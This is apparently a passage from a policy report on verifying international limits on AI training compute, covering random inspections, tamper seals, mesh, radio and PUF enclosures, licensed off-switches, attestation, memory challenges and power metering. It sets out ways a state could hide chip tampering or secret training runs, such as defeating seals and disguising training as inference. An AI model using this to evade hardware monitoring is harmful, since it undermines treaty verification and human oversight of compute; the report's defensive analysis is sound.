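A cheater might alter fewer chips and use them for longer, so that a smaller share of its fleet was altered at any time. Shavit calculates that this would increase its chance of escaping detection by less than 5%, because inspectors would have more opportunities to sample each chip.

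### Computing done before discovery

Someone who began a 56-day run like DeepSeek's just after an annual inspection would have the finished model about ten months before the next inspection. That inspection might still find the altered chips, and this risk helps deter tampering, but it would be too late to stop the run. Shavit suggests sampling chips continuously and looking for runs that have reached only a fraction of the forbidden size, though detecting smaller runs requires more checks.

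The time available to detect secret work may also shrink during an agreement. In Gan's main example, a country is six months behind the leader when both pause. At first it would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen position. Two years later it would need only 5.7 months, because both countries have kept adding computing power. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive to remain a deterrent, and after about 19 months it costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to about 32 months. Gan presents the numbers as an illustration rather than a forecast, but the problem would affect any agreement that lets the stock of chips grow.

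Nuclear arms control has usually had more time to detect violations. Baker reports that the United States accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty about five years after Russia began developing a banned missile. He thinks this was probably still before the missile gave Russia a substantial advantage. Detection that slow would be useless against a two-month training run.

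### Scheduled, random and short-notice visits

A scheduled visit works best against changes that the owner can't undo, such as edited circuits inside a chip. It is much weaker against an extra cable or a swapped tray, because technicians can restore the agreed configuration the day before and redo the changes afterwards. A cheater who knows the dates can also plan around them. If inspections take place every three months, there is enough time between them for a 56-day run.

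Random timing removes this certainty, but the visits still have to be frequent. With an average of four visits a year at independent random times, a given 56-day period has a 54% chance of passing without a visit. Raising the chance of at least one visit to 95% would take about 20 visits a year. Baker puts the IAEA's total at about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, which at that rate would cover only about 150 data centres. Visiting less often and relying on monitoring between visits would probably be more practical.

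Even a randomly timed visit is much less useful if the owner learns of it well in advance. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreements required 24 hours' notice for certain inspections. After Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections, states adopted agreements called Additional Protocols, which let inspectors demand access with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases.

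Suppose a data centre has 40,000 GPUs, four to a tray, and ten technicians who each need ten minutes to restore a tray. With 24 hours' notice, they could restore 1,440 trays, or 5,760 GPUs. With two hours' notice, they could restore 120 trays, or 480 GPUs, which would still be enough to hide tampering with 1% of the GPUs. Short notice therefore limits the scale of cheating but doesn't prevent it. The inspectors should also keep the list of chosen devices secret until they are inside and watching the exits, and then open each device within minutes of naming it.

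The nuclear record is encouraging, though it doesn't show how much of the success came from timing. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under the IAEA's standard safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to but never did. Inspections seem to have deterred diversion, but some states that wanted weapons built secret facilities instead, which the older inspection system repeatedly failed to find. In three of the four countries where the IAEA investigated such facilities, it learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. Good inspections of declared chips could similarly push a cheater towards undeclared ones.

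Visits can become less frequent over time. Once the IAEA concludes that a country with an Additional Protocol has no secret nuclear facilities, it inspects declared sites less often and analyses fewer samples. An AI agreement could offer the same reward, which would give honest provers a reason to cooperate with the stricter inspections at the start.

### Practising on copies

All these estimates depend on how often inspections detect tampering, and a determined state could lower that rate by practising. It could buy the same GPUs, seals and cameras, build a copy of the monitored hall, and test methods in secret until one reliably left no trace. If practice reduced the chance of recognising an altered chip from 50% to 1%, the 300 checks would have only a 3% chance of detecting tampering if 1% of the chips were altered, far below the 25% needed in the example.

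The usual reply is that a covert attacker, unlike an open one, has to succeed every time. This reply is weak if sampling is the only defence, since 300 checks would include only about three of the altered chips. It is stronger if seals or cameras also watch the chips during the tampering, because the attacker would have to get past them 400 times to alter 400 GPUs. If each attempt had an independent 99% chance of going unnoticed, the chance that at least one was noticed would be 98%. Even at 99.9%, it would be 33%, which is still enough to deter the attacker in the example.

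However, the attempts may not be independent. If practice has revealed a flaw that works on every seal of one type, the four-hundredth attempt is no riskier than the first. The verifier can make practice less useful by mixing several types of seal and not announcing which tests it will run on the sampled devices. It can also keep some of those devices and re-examine them when better instruments become available, so the attacker would have to prepare for tests that didn't exist when it practised.

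## Can seals and enclosures reveal or stop tampering?

Random checks deter tampering only if inspectors can tell an altered machine from an untouched one, and an owner who practises on copies will look for changes that leave no mark. Seals and enclosures are meant to make such changes harder to hide. The simplest is a numbered strip across a lid, and the most elaborate is a shell whose secret key is erased when someone drills through it. Engineers developed them mostly for nuclear inspections, bank computers and payment terminals, where the protected objects are usually cooler than AI chips and need fewer repairs.

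### Seals

A seal is a strip, wire loop or coating designed to break or deform if someone removes it. Some also have a pattern that is hard to copy, such as particles scattered at random through resin. An inspector photographs the pattern when fitting the seal and compares it with the photograph on the next visit. Simple seals need no battery, don't interfere with cooling and would fit racks that are already in use.

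Roger Johnston and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States spent years testing commercial and government seals, and found ways to defeat all of the hundreds they examined. Most of the attacks took minutes and needed only simple tools. An inspector who checks only a seal's serial number will miss a good forgery, but Johnston's team found that inspectors could detect tampering much better if they knew what a particular attack looked like.

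Seals that take minutes to defeat would not delay tampering much in a data centre. The 2,048 GPUs that DeepSeek used for its V3 model would fill 512 trays. If each tray had one seal that took five minutes to defeat, one technician could open them all in about 43 hours. Seals are therefore useful mainly when cameras cover the aisle or when an inspector later examines some of them closely.

Every time a technician replaces a part, someone has to break a seal and fit a new one. If the owner's staff do this alone, they need a supply of genuine seals, which they could also use to cover up tampering. To prevent this, the verifier would have to send someone to each repair or let broken trays wait until the next visit.

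### Wrapping the electronics in a mesh

A mesh detects tampering electronically instead of showing it visually, as a seal does. Fine conductive lines cover the circuit board on every side, and a circuit inside constantly measures their electrical resistance. If a drill cuts a line, the resistance changes and the circuit erases the device's keys.

Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019) examined two commercial enclosures for *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*. IBM wraps its security processor in a flexible envelope with four layers of lines, at most 0.3 millimetres apart on the most sensitive layer. Hard, opaque resin covers the envelope. The layout of the lines differs from device to device, and other sensors detect light inside. An HP module used a much coarser mesh, with lines a millimetre wide and a millimetre apart, in two covers pressed tightly against the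 board. Prying the covers apart released the pressure and triggered the alarm.

Both designs need a battery, since an attacker could otherwise switch off the power and then drill. The battery is also their main practical weakness. If it runs flat, the device loses its keys and nobody can be sure that it is intact. The manufacturer has to arm the mesh at the factory, so it is active during shipping, when heat and vibration can be worse than in the data centre and may cause a false alarm. Suppliers usually send these modules by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM specified an operating temperature of only 10 to 35°C for one of these processors.

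### What a Level 4 certificate is worth

The main American standard for such devices is FIPS 140, which has four levels. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) explains that devices at Level 3 and above are expected to detect physical attacks and erase their secrets in response. Their designs can vary widely. One Level 3 product, which Amazon uses to manage its customers' keys, relies on a hard metal case with a switch under the cover.

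Level 4 is the highest, but it doesn't necessarily mean a finer mesh. HP's module was certified at both Level 3 and Level 4, and the only difference Immler and colleagues could find was that the Level 4 version also erased its keys outside a certain temperature range.

Few products have reached Level 4. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four on sale, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Most protect small security processors, but HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, a page about a commercial partner, advertises a whole server as the first of its kind with a Level 4 certificate and says outsiders can't get at the data even with physical access.

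Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of any of the four, though their makers have published little about how the defences work. Researchers did break an older IBM security processor. In the best-known attack, made public in 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted keys through a flaw in the software's commands and left the enclosure intact. The security engineer Ross Anderson had earlier judged that model's physical protection to be good. A sealed enclosure around an AI chip could fail in the same way, because the chip still has to accept data and commands from its owner.

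Petrie and Aarne think that a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they find it hard to estimate how much it would cost to defeat each additional device. An AI agreement can tolerate a few successful attacks, so that cost matters more than whether an attack is possible. A FIPS certificate doesn't provide it. Some other certification schemes come closer, because their testers score how much effort an attack takes. Immler and colleagues point out that those schemes assume some attack will always be possible.

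### Radio waves inside the case

A mesh is expensive to make and hard to extend to a whole server. Staat and colleagues tried filling the case with radio waves instead. One antenna transmits across a range of frequencies, and another receives the signal after it has bounced off the metal walls and everything between them. The result is a fingerprint of the interior. Opening the lid, moving a cable or inserting a probe changes the reflections. The monitor compares each new measurement with a reference taken when the machine was known to be intact, and raises an alarm if

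$$\operatorname{dist}(H_{\text{ref}}, H_{\text{now}}) > T$$

where $H_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference, $H_{\text{now}}$ is the new measurement, $\operatorname{dist}$ is a measure of how much they differ, and $T$ is the threshold.

A robot pushed needles through small holes in the lid. In an empty metal box, the system reliably detected needles 0.1 millimetres wide once they were 16 millimetres inside. Detection was harder in a running server because its temperature changed and its fans moved. In the server, it reliably detected needles 1 millimetre wide at a depth of 40 millimetres over ten days.

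The radio method is attractive for AI hardware because a few antennas can cover a large and complicated space, engineers can add them to existing machines, and a technician can open the case for a repair and then take a new reference. Under an AI agreement, the verifier would have to witness that step, because otherwise the owner could alter the machine before taking the new reference. The system also needs a battery, because the monitor must treat any loss of power as a possible intrusion. Some parts of the case may reflect too little signal for the monitor to detect changes there, unless the designer adds more antennas.

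Choosing the threshold is difficult. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues (2025) tested a desktop computer using a narrow band of frequencies, which would cause fewer problems with radio regulators. When they set the threshold with the fan off and then switched the fan on, 83% of the readings from the untouched computer were false alarms. Raising the threshold eliminated the false alarms, but the system then missed 77% of the needles.

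Adding a panel of 64 small reflectors that software can adjust greatly improved detection. With the panel tuned to cancel the fan's effect, and the threshold set while the fan was running, the system had no false alarms in the test and missed about 23% of the needles. The needles were only 0.3 millimetres wide, so larger intrusions should be easier to detect.

The panel also helps against an attacker who has practised on a copy. Such an attacker might learn how an intrusion changes the signal and then transmit another signal to hide the change. If the monitor keeps the reflectors' settings secret, the attacker doesn't know what to transmit. In simulated attacks of this kind, the system missed fewer than 10% of intrusions at the most favourable frequencies. But the measuring equipment in these experiments stood outside the computer, where a real attacker could have reached it.

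### A key that depends on the enclosure

A physically unclonable function (PUF) can remove the need for a battery while the device is off. Immler and colleagues built a cover from ordinary flexible circuit board with a fine mesh of crossing electrodes. The capacitance of each crossing, which is how much electrical charge it can store, varies slightly from one cover to the next. When the device starts, a circuit inside measures these differences and computes a secret key from them, which unlocks the device's other secrets.

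The circuit doesn't need to store this key while the power is off. If someone drills through the cover, the capacitances change, the circuit calculates the wrong key, and the secrets stay locked. This would suit AI chips that spend weeks in a crate or a warehouse. The damage is also evidence of tampering, because a chip that can't recover its signing key can't answer the verifier's checks.

The PUF protects the device only until it starts. After that, the key is in use, and Petrie and Aarne note that deriving the key again might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. The cover therefore also needs sensors that react within milliseconds while the device is running.

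Capacitance also changes with temperature, humidity and age, so the device has to correct small errors to avoid locking out its owner on a hot day. The same correction can hide a small amount of damage. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this conflict between sensitivity and tolerance a "dilemma".

Immler and colleagues measured 115 covers and attacked several. They found that a cover would very probably reveal a hole 0.3 millimetres wide if the attacker made no repairs. When they repaired the damage around such a hole, so little of the key changed that an attacker might have been able to guess the changed part by computer, but a second type of measurement would still have detected the attack. They made some of the attacks easier than they would be in practice, and they aimed for protection comparable to Level 3 rather than Level 4.

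In *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, Maringer and Hiller (2025) calculated how many measured points such a cover needs if an attacker destroys part of it and reads the rest. In one practical case, it needs at least 459 to meet the usual security standard of leaving the attacker about $2^{128}$ possible keys to try. They showed that about 1,400 would be enough even if the attacker could read most of the cover. They also proved that earlier error-correction methods couldn't reach the required security without leaking information about the key. The 2019 experiments are therefore good evidence that drilling disturbs a cover, but weaker evidence that the key is safe afterwards.

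### Getting the heat out

None of these experiments involved a modern AI chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on physical protection concerns smartcards and other low-power devices, and that existing techniques haven't been tested extensively on the chips used to train AI. The start-up TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, but no independent team has published an attack on its product or on any other enclosure around a current AI chip, so people outside these projects can't yet say how much protection the enclosures offer.

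Heat is the most obvious difference. Petrie and Aarne put the power draw of NVIDIA's B200, from the generation before Rubin, at up to 1,200 watts. A Vera Rubin rack can draw nearly 2,800 watts per GPU, including the rack's other parts. Almost all of that turns into heat, which has to leave the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in.

The protective layer could go between the chip and the metal plate that cools it, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well, so there would be little room for a mesh. Alternatively, the cooling plate could go inside the enclosure, which would then need openings for air or liquid.

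For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal-coated foam, so nobody can see or reach straight through. A radio system could also use the foam's irregular shape as part of its fingerprint. For liquid cooling, pipes could pass through a similar layer. Alternatively, the liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall of the enclosure. This would leave no path for a probe along the pipe, but it would add equipment that can leak or fail.

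The published radio tests used air-cooled computers, and a fan disrupted one of the tests. Pumps and moving coolant might cause similar problems. Heat could disturb a PUF cover even more, since an AI chip can go from idle to full power in moments. A cover that tolerates those temperature swings may also fail to detect a careful intruder.

### Chip, tray, rack or building

Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures ranging from one around a single chip to one around an entire data centre. The table compares the options for a data centre of 40,000 GPUs, using the layout of NVIDIA's current racks. The third column shows how many enclosures someone would have to break to free 2,048 GPUs.

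| Enclosure around | Number needed | Breaks for 2,048 GPUs | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each chip | 40,000 | 2,048 | The factory can add it early, and tampering probably takes laboratory tools | Little room for heat to escape; all data leaving the chip needs encryption |
| Each tray | 10,000 | 512 | Cooling plates fit inside, and the shape is standard | Many pipes and connectors pass through the wall |
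| Each rack | About 555 | 29 | It also covers the cables between GPUs | Parts inside will fail, and technicians need access |
| The building | 1 | 1 | No changes to the machines | The owner's staff work inside |

Larger enclosures are quicker to develop because they don't have to fit one particular chip, but each successful break exposes more chips. Suppose the verifier had an independent 1% chance of noticing each break. An owner who had to open 29 racks would face about a 25% chance of discovery, compared with more than 99% for 512 trays. A rack enclosure would therefore have to be much harder to open unnoticed than a tray enclosure to deter tampering equally well.

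The need for repairs is another reason to keep enclosures small. An enclosure is most secure if it is never reopened after sealing. If each GPU had a 5% chance of failing in a year, a sealed tray of four would have about a 19% chance of losing at least one, and a sealed rack would lose three or four on average. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare GPUs, as makers of solid-state drives do with spare memory. This would be easier in NVIDIA's racks, where all the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where a failed chip obstructs its neighbours' traffic. At the same failure rate, a rack would need about ten spares to last three years, costing $300,000 at $30,000 per GPU.

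Protecting the building is the most familiar approach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which aims to protect AI models from theft, calls for shielded racks inside a building built with radio shielding, protected cable routes and entrances that stop one person from slipping in behind another. These measures keep out strangers but not the owner's staff, so an agreement would also need guards or cameras that the verifier trusts.

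A small enclosure around the most sensitive circuits can be combined with a larger one that keeps tools away from it. For an agreement that has to work with existing chips, a tray enclosure that both sides can open and reseal together seems the most practical starting point. Trays could still be repaired, and an owner would have to defeat hundreds of these enclosures to gain much. However, the verifier would have to keep staff nearby, or the operator would have to leave broken trays idle until the verifier's staff arrived.

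### When evidence is enough

Evidence of tampering is enough to verify a treaty if the risk of discovery deters states from cheating. A battery and a self-destruct mechanism would then mainly add cost and the risk of accidents.

A promise about future chip use needs a response to tampering as well as detection, because a state that left the agreement could cut open all its enclosures in public and still have 40,000 working GPUs.

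A battery-free PUF cover can prevent someone who drills into a chip while it is off from getting a key, but it has no stored energy to damage the chip. An enclosure that must destroy an unpowered chip needs its own energy source for as long as the protection is supposed to last.

### Erasing keys or disabling the chip

Erasing the chip's keys is the less drastic response to tampering. It protects any model stored inside and prevents the chip from signing further reports. Security processors already do this. After a false alarm, both parties could restore the keys once an inspector confirmed that the chip was intact. But a GPU can still compute without its signing key, so an owner who no longer cares about the verifier's checks could go on using it.

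O'Gara and colleagues suggest erasing something the chip needs to start, such as a key for its firmware or the calibration values that let it exchange data with other parts. Erasure would then come closer to disabling the chip, as long as the owner can't get a replacement for what was erased. Firmware shared across chips could leak from the manufacturer, so calibration values that differ from chip to chip would be safer. A capable state might still learn to measure them again.

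Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to disable a chip permanently. The enclosure could store electrical charge and release it into the chip at a destructive voltage, which would require no change to the chip's design. Alternatively, the designer could scatter thousands or millions of antifuses through the chip. An antifuse is a tiny gap that closes permanently under high voltage, and the wrong pattern of closed gaps would stop the chip from working. This damage should be very hard to reverse, but antifuses can't be added to existing chips. A more experimental idea is to coat the chip with a material that releases intense heat.

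*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (Florentine F, 2025) reports eight trials of a cruder method, small explosive charges, on an NVIDIA P100, a data-centre GPU from 2016. Four clearly destroyed the chip and one knocked it loose. The other three left it intact or had no clear effect. The talk recommends the method as "suitable for immediate deployment", but these results don't seem to support that. Few operators would accept 40,000 explosive charges in a building where technicians swap parts every day, and the talk acknowledges that users would also need permits, trained staff and containers that make the charges safe to transport.

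The trials tested only whether a charge could destroy a chip. A complete system would also have to detect the intrusion and act before the attacker could interfere, without going off by mistake. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alerts could disrupt training on thousands of chips. A sensible compromise would be to erase keys after an ambiguous reading and destroy the chip only when several independent sensors agree. This would give up some security, because an attacker who could disable one of those sensors might prevent the destruction.

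### Thousands of small locks

In 2025, Petrie proposed embedded off-switches that would not need a shell around the chip. Thousands of security blocks inside the chip would each control a simple operation, such as addition or directing data left or right, and would need regular licences to keep working.

When the chip starts, every block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the licence issuer. The issuer signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature and raises its allowance by a fixed amount. Each operation uses some of the allowance, and when none is left, the block stops its part of the chip. Petrie chose to make the chip stop unless someone keeps approving its use because a command to switch off might never reach a smuggled chip in a shielded room.

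Unlike an enclosure, the design needs no battery, doesn't obstruct cooling, and lets technicians open the machine whenever they like. An attacker can get inside an enclosure by breaching its mesh at one point, but disabling one block gains them almost nothing. If each attempt had an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of disabling 1,000 blocks in a row would be about 1 in 23,000.

Extra components weaken a system if a flaw in any one of them lets the attacker in, but strengthen it if the attacker has to defeat nearly all of them and the same method doesn't work on every one. Many security engineers would be uneasy about Petrie's design. O'Gara and colleagues, for instance, suggest reducing the number of components that need defending, but their advice suits a different situation from Petrie's design.

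That condition is the design's weakest point. Ansari doubts that such small blocks have room for the protections found in smartcards, but lack of space alone doesn't seem to rule them out. Even if protection made each block ten times larger, 10,000 of them would take up only about 1.2% of a Rubin GPU. Petrie also cites a compact encryption circuit that has some built-in protection against side channels and that he thinks would be small enough to include in tens of thousands of blocks.

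The more serious version of the objection is that the blocks may not be independent. They share a power supply and a piece of silicon, and most would share a design. A disturbance that defeats one poorly protected block might defeat thousands at once, and the 1 in 23,000 figure would no longer apply. Besides the usual defences against glitching, Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block. Some would use different cryptography, and others would use no cryptography, only a long list of secret bits that the licence issuer also holds. This is a reasonable answer, but testing whether it works would require attacking a manufactured chip.

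The blocks would also cause problems for honest owners. Petrie acknowledges that placing thousands of them could complicate a chip's layout, and that a flaw in them might prevent legitimate use. Each renewal would send about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, which could worry operators who keep their data centres disconnected from the internet.

An off-switch can't replace seals or enclosures, because a licensed chip would keep working if someone added an unrecorded cable or copied its signing key. But the issuer could require inspectors to find the enclosures intact before it renewed the licences. A broken seal would then idle the chips within days or weeks without destroying them. After a false alarm, the owner would lose some computing time but keep its hardware. A state that left the agreement would have to defeat the off-switch before its chips stopped.

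## How are the machines monitored between inspections?

An enclosure that registers a break-in is of little use if nobody finds out until the next inspection. For example, a technician might remove a compute tray from its rack at two in the morning, replace a faulty network card and have the tray running again twenty minutes later. The repair would look routine, but the new card could pass data along a route that isn't in the agreed record. An inspector choosing at random among the data centre's 10,000 trays would probably never open this one. Monitoring is meant to flag the tray within hours.

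### At the door and in the aisle

Guards and access logs monitor the entrance. If both parties staff it, they know at once who has gone in, and they can check tools and spare parts. In the example, the log would show that a technician entered at 1:50 with a boxed network card and left at 2:40 with another. It wouldn't show which tray the technician opened or whether the box's contents matched its label. Comparing the log with other records can reveal visits worth investigating, such as one at night with no matching fault report.

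Cameras cover the hall. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras, which inspectors would check on site. Data centres usually have security cameras already, but the owner controls them and could edit the footage. A camera installed under an agreement could sign its images with a key inside its sealed housing. It could also send the verifier a short fingerprint of each recording while the images stay in the building. If the owner later replaced the footage, it would not match the fingerprint.

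A camera facing the rack would record the tray coming out. It could not distinguish the altered card from a genuine one, and the technician's back might block the view. But someone could review the footage of every repair. If 5% of GPUs failed each year, a data centre with 40,000 of them would need only five or six GPU repairs a day. Other parts fail too, but the total should still be manageable, especially if software picks out the moments when a rack is open. The verifier would learn of the opening that night only if the owner let alerts leave the building, and otherwise would have to wait for the next visit.

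### Signals from the tray

The "all OK" signals that Petrie and Aarne recommend would reveal the opening sooner. Like an attestation report, each signal needs a signature and a fresh number. The enclosure must also stop sending signals once someone opens it, and resume only after both parties have reset it. Otherwise, a technician could open the tray just after one signal and close it before the next. With a signal every minute, the verifier would know within about a minute that something had happened to the tray, but not whether it was a repair, a fault or tampering.

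Frequent signals also create more false alarms. If 10,000 trays each send one a minute, the verifier should receive 14.4 million a day. If the network loses one in a million, about 14 will go missing every day. Waiting for three missed signals in a row would eliminate almost all of these alarms and delay a real one by only two minutes. It wouldn't prevent false alarms when a broken switch cuts off a whole hall.

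A power meter on the tray would show the tray's power use drop to zero and recover twenty minutes later. Temperature sensors would show the same event more slowly, as the metal cooled. A meter on the whole rack might not reveal the event, because each of the 18 compute trays uses only about 5% of the rack's power, and ordinary work can cause larger swings.

None of these sensors would identify the new card, which uses far less power than the four GPUs beside it. Even a substitute GPU might not stand out. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) compared several NVIDIA A100 GPUs and found that their energy use per calculation agreed to within 2 to 3%.

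### Firmware checks at random times

Attestation could reveal the new card itself, since NVIDIA's newest network cards can sign reports. If the card's key isn't on the agreed list, the first check after the restart will fail. But the check would pass if the owner had copied the old card's key into the new one, or had added a part that doesn't sign anything, such as a cable.

If the firmware were checked only at start-up, the owner could change it afterwards, so Baker and colleagues suggest repeating the check at random times and requiring a fast reply. This gives the owner little time to restore the approved firmware or forward the request to an unaltered machine. With one check an hour on average, unapproved firmware that ran for ten minutes would have about a 15% chance of being checked. If it ran for a whole day, it would almost certainly be checked.

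Baker and colleagues warn that such checks may be incompatible with an air gap, which keeps a network physically disconnected from the outside. One solution might be to put the device that sends the queries inside the building, where both parties can guard it.

Together, the signals and records show who opened which tray and when, though they don't prove that the card is malicious. An inspector could then examine that tray the next morning instead of relying on a random sample. The owner could avoid that inspection only by making the night's work look like an ordinary repair in every record, or by falsifying several records consistently.

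### Data on demand

A timed memory challenge tests a machine without relying on a secret key inside it. The verifier asks for an answer that depends on a large amount of data and sets a deadline that the machine can meet only if the data is stored nearby.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) built such a test for GPUs in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. The verifier loads a large block of random data into the GPU's own memory, then sends a fresh random number at an unpredictable moment. The GPU has to combine this number with data from all over the block, and each step determines where it must read next, so it can't fetch everything in advance. The GPU returns a short result, and the verifier checks both the result and the time it took.

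One test used an H100 and a 60-gigabyte block. Answering a challenge took at least 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the server's main memory instead of the GPU's. When a language model with 72 billion parameters ran on the same GPU, the model and the block didn't both fit, so part of the block moved to main memory and the answers slowed down noticeably. The challenges came at random intervals of up to two minutes and had almost no effect on the GPU's speed or power use. But an H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an honest owner would lose most of it to the block.

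The extra delay is roughly

$$\Delta T \approx \frac{S}{B}$$

where $S$ is the amount of data that has to travel and $B$ is the speed of the link it travels over. With a link ten times as fast, the 350 milliseconds would shrink to 35. This could be a problem in racks like NVIDIA's NVL72, where the fast links might let a neighbouring GPU supply the data quickly enough to escape notice.

A distant helper is easier to rule out. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer that arrives less than a millisecond late can't have involved a helper more than 100 kilometres away. The helper could still be in the next room. Monfared and colleagues add a test that identifies the model of GPU from tiny rounding differences in its arithmetic, but they accept that another GPU of the same model could answer instead. The verifier of an AI agreement would be worried about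 an unrecorded GPU doing exactly that, so inspectors would still have to check the cables.

Monfared and colleagues haven't set formal thresholds or measured how often the test would raise false alarms or miss a violation. They describe their measurements as indicators rather than proof. The altered network card would pass this test because it leaves the GPU's memory unchanged.

### No room left

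A memory challenge can also show that a machine has no space for anything hidden. The verifier fills the entire memory with random data, which can't be compressed, and then asks for pieces of it back. A machine that has kept some space for a secret model must have thrown away some of the random data.

For example, if the owner of a Rubin GPU kept 10 of its 288 gigabytes of memory for something else, about 3.5% of the random data would be missing. 100 requests for randomly chosen pieces would then have a 97% chance of including at least one that the GPU couldn't answer. Filling the memory of all 72 GPUs in a rack would take about three and a half minutes over a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second. Filling the storage drives, which could also hold a secret model, might take hours.

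The machine can't do its normal work during the test, so the best time is probably just after a repair, before it returns to service. The test would erase anything the technician had left in the memory the verifier knows about. But the owner could move the hidden data to another machine and bring it back later, unless the verifier disconnected the links or filled both machines at once. The test also can't reveal memory the verifier doesn't know about, such as an extra chip on the new network card.

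### Does the electricity add up?

Every calculation uses energy, so a verifier could compare the electricity a machine consumes with what its declared work should need. Wasil and colleagues thought in 2024 that measuring a whole site's consumption might detect only large violations. Metering individual machines is more precise, but Baker and colleagues point out that a chip's rate of computation is not simple to work out from outside. AI chips may use anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of their theoretical capacity, depending on the task and how well engineers have written the program.

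Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. They assumed that the verifier can confirm what the declared work was and that the owner really did it. The owner can then hide at most

$$C_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{(r_{\max} - r_{\min})\,C_{\text{declared}} + \Delta E_0}{r_{\text{hidden}}}$$

operations. Here $C_{\text{declared}}$ is the number of declared operations, and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the most and least energy that each might need. $\Delta E_0$ is the uncertainty about the energy the machine uses for everything else, and $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is the least energy a hidden operation could need.

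On an A100, a declared operation in a common 16-bit number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The hidden operation that needed the least energy used about 0.51. If the verifier allows 2.19 picojoules for each declared operation but the owner uses only 1.10, the difference is enough to run about two hidden operations.

Hidden work also needs time on the GPU, so a busy GPU has less room for it. In the worst case, declared work uses 42% of the GPU's capacity, and the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the GPU's full capacity. The second figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast. Training commonly reaches about half of a chip's theoretical peak, which is close to the 42% in the worst case.

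The 1.16 figure is an upper limit that assumes every condition favors the cheater at once. But Kimpson and colleagues also demonstrated the cheating in practice by running pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one with hidden work and one without. The hidden work reached 41% of the GPU's capacity.

### Where the errors come from

The number format has the largest effect on energy per operation. Switching from the format that uses the most energy to the one that uses the least reduced it by a factor of 13.5, so the verifier has to confirm which format the owner used. The data changed it by a factor of nearly two, since multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors than multiplying varied numbers. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the chip's clock speed and voltage could change it by another factor of about 1.5, but they couldn't control the clock in their experiments. The idle GPU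 drew 63 watts when cold and 96 watts just after heavy work.

These figures came from the GPU's own energy counter. Inspectors using an external meter would have to account for electricity lost in power conversion and used for cooling. Baker and colleagues add that training programs often repeat calculations instead of storing the results, so an honest owner may use more energy than the job seems to require. Inspectors would also have to look for unmetered power cables and backup generators.

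More information reduces the uncertainty, as the results from Kimpson and colleagues show. Each row adds a condition to those above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work the meter can't exclude, as a share of the GPU's capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| How much energy the declared work needs, from running it again | 34% |
| The hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two tested pieces of a language model | 7.1% |
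| The GPU was never cold and idle during the period | 5.9% |

The later rows are less certain than the first. Running the declared work again helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the owner's GPU, and nobody can yet measure that reliably in this setting. Without the clock speed, the figure stays at about 100%. An antenna near the rack might eventually be able to detect it.

If 5.9% of the computing capacity could be hidden across a data centre of 40,000 GPUs, it would equal about 2,360 GPUs, more than the 2,048 that DeepSeek used to train V3. This is a rough illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues tested individual A100s and don't extend their calculation to whole facilities. Still, power accounting alone seems unlikely to rule out a secret training run of that size.

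Power readings may be better at showing what kind of work a GPU is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work on an H200 with 97% accuracy, including on models their classifier had not been trained on. The step that updates the model's weights made training especially recognisable.

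An owner could rewrite its training program to hide this pattern, so Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 power traces of training disguised as inference in four ways. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) is a similar study with 59 disguised training jobs, but it uses readings from the GPU's own sensors, which an owner could fake. According to Kimpson and colleagues, classifiers that use such readings lose accuracy when the owner disguises the work.

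### Missile factories and nuclear cameras

Rival states have accepted continuous monitoring before. START I, signed in 1991, limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons and let each side station monitors permanently at certain missile factories. Up to 30 Americans at a time lived and worked beside the Russian plant at Votkinsk. They watched its perimeter and exits and could inspect any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile covered by the treaty. Americans had been at Votkinsk since 1988 under the earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and stayed until START I expired in 2009.

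Baker thinks this order was typical, since the strongest nuclear monitoring systems all grew out of weaker ones. He found no known major failure in the system that included START I. He suggests that an AI agreement could also begin with limited monitoring.

This kind of monitoring would work well at a data centre's loading bay. A full rack is too large to carry out unnoticed, so monitors at the exits could make it much harder to divert thousands of GPUs. But the monitors at Votkinsk were there to count missiles leaving the factory, not to watch every change inside it. Exit monitors could miss a network card, which fits in a coat pocket, and the altered card in the example does its damage without leaving the building.

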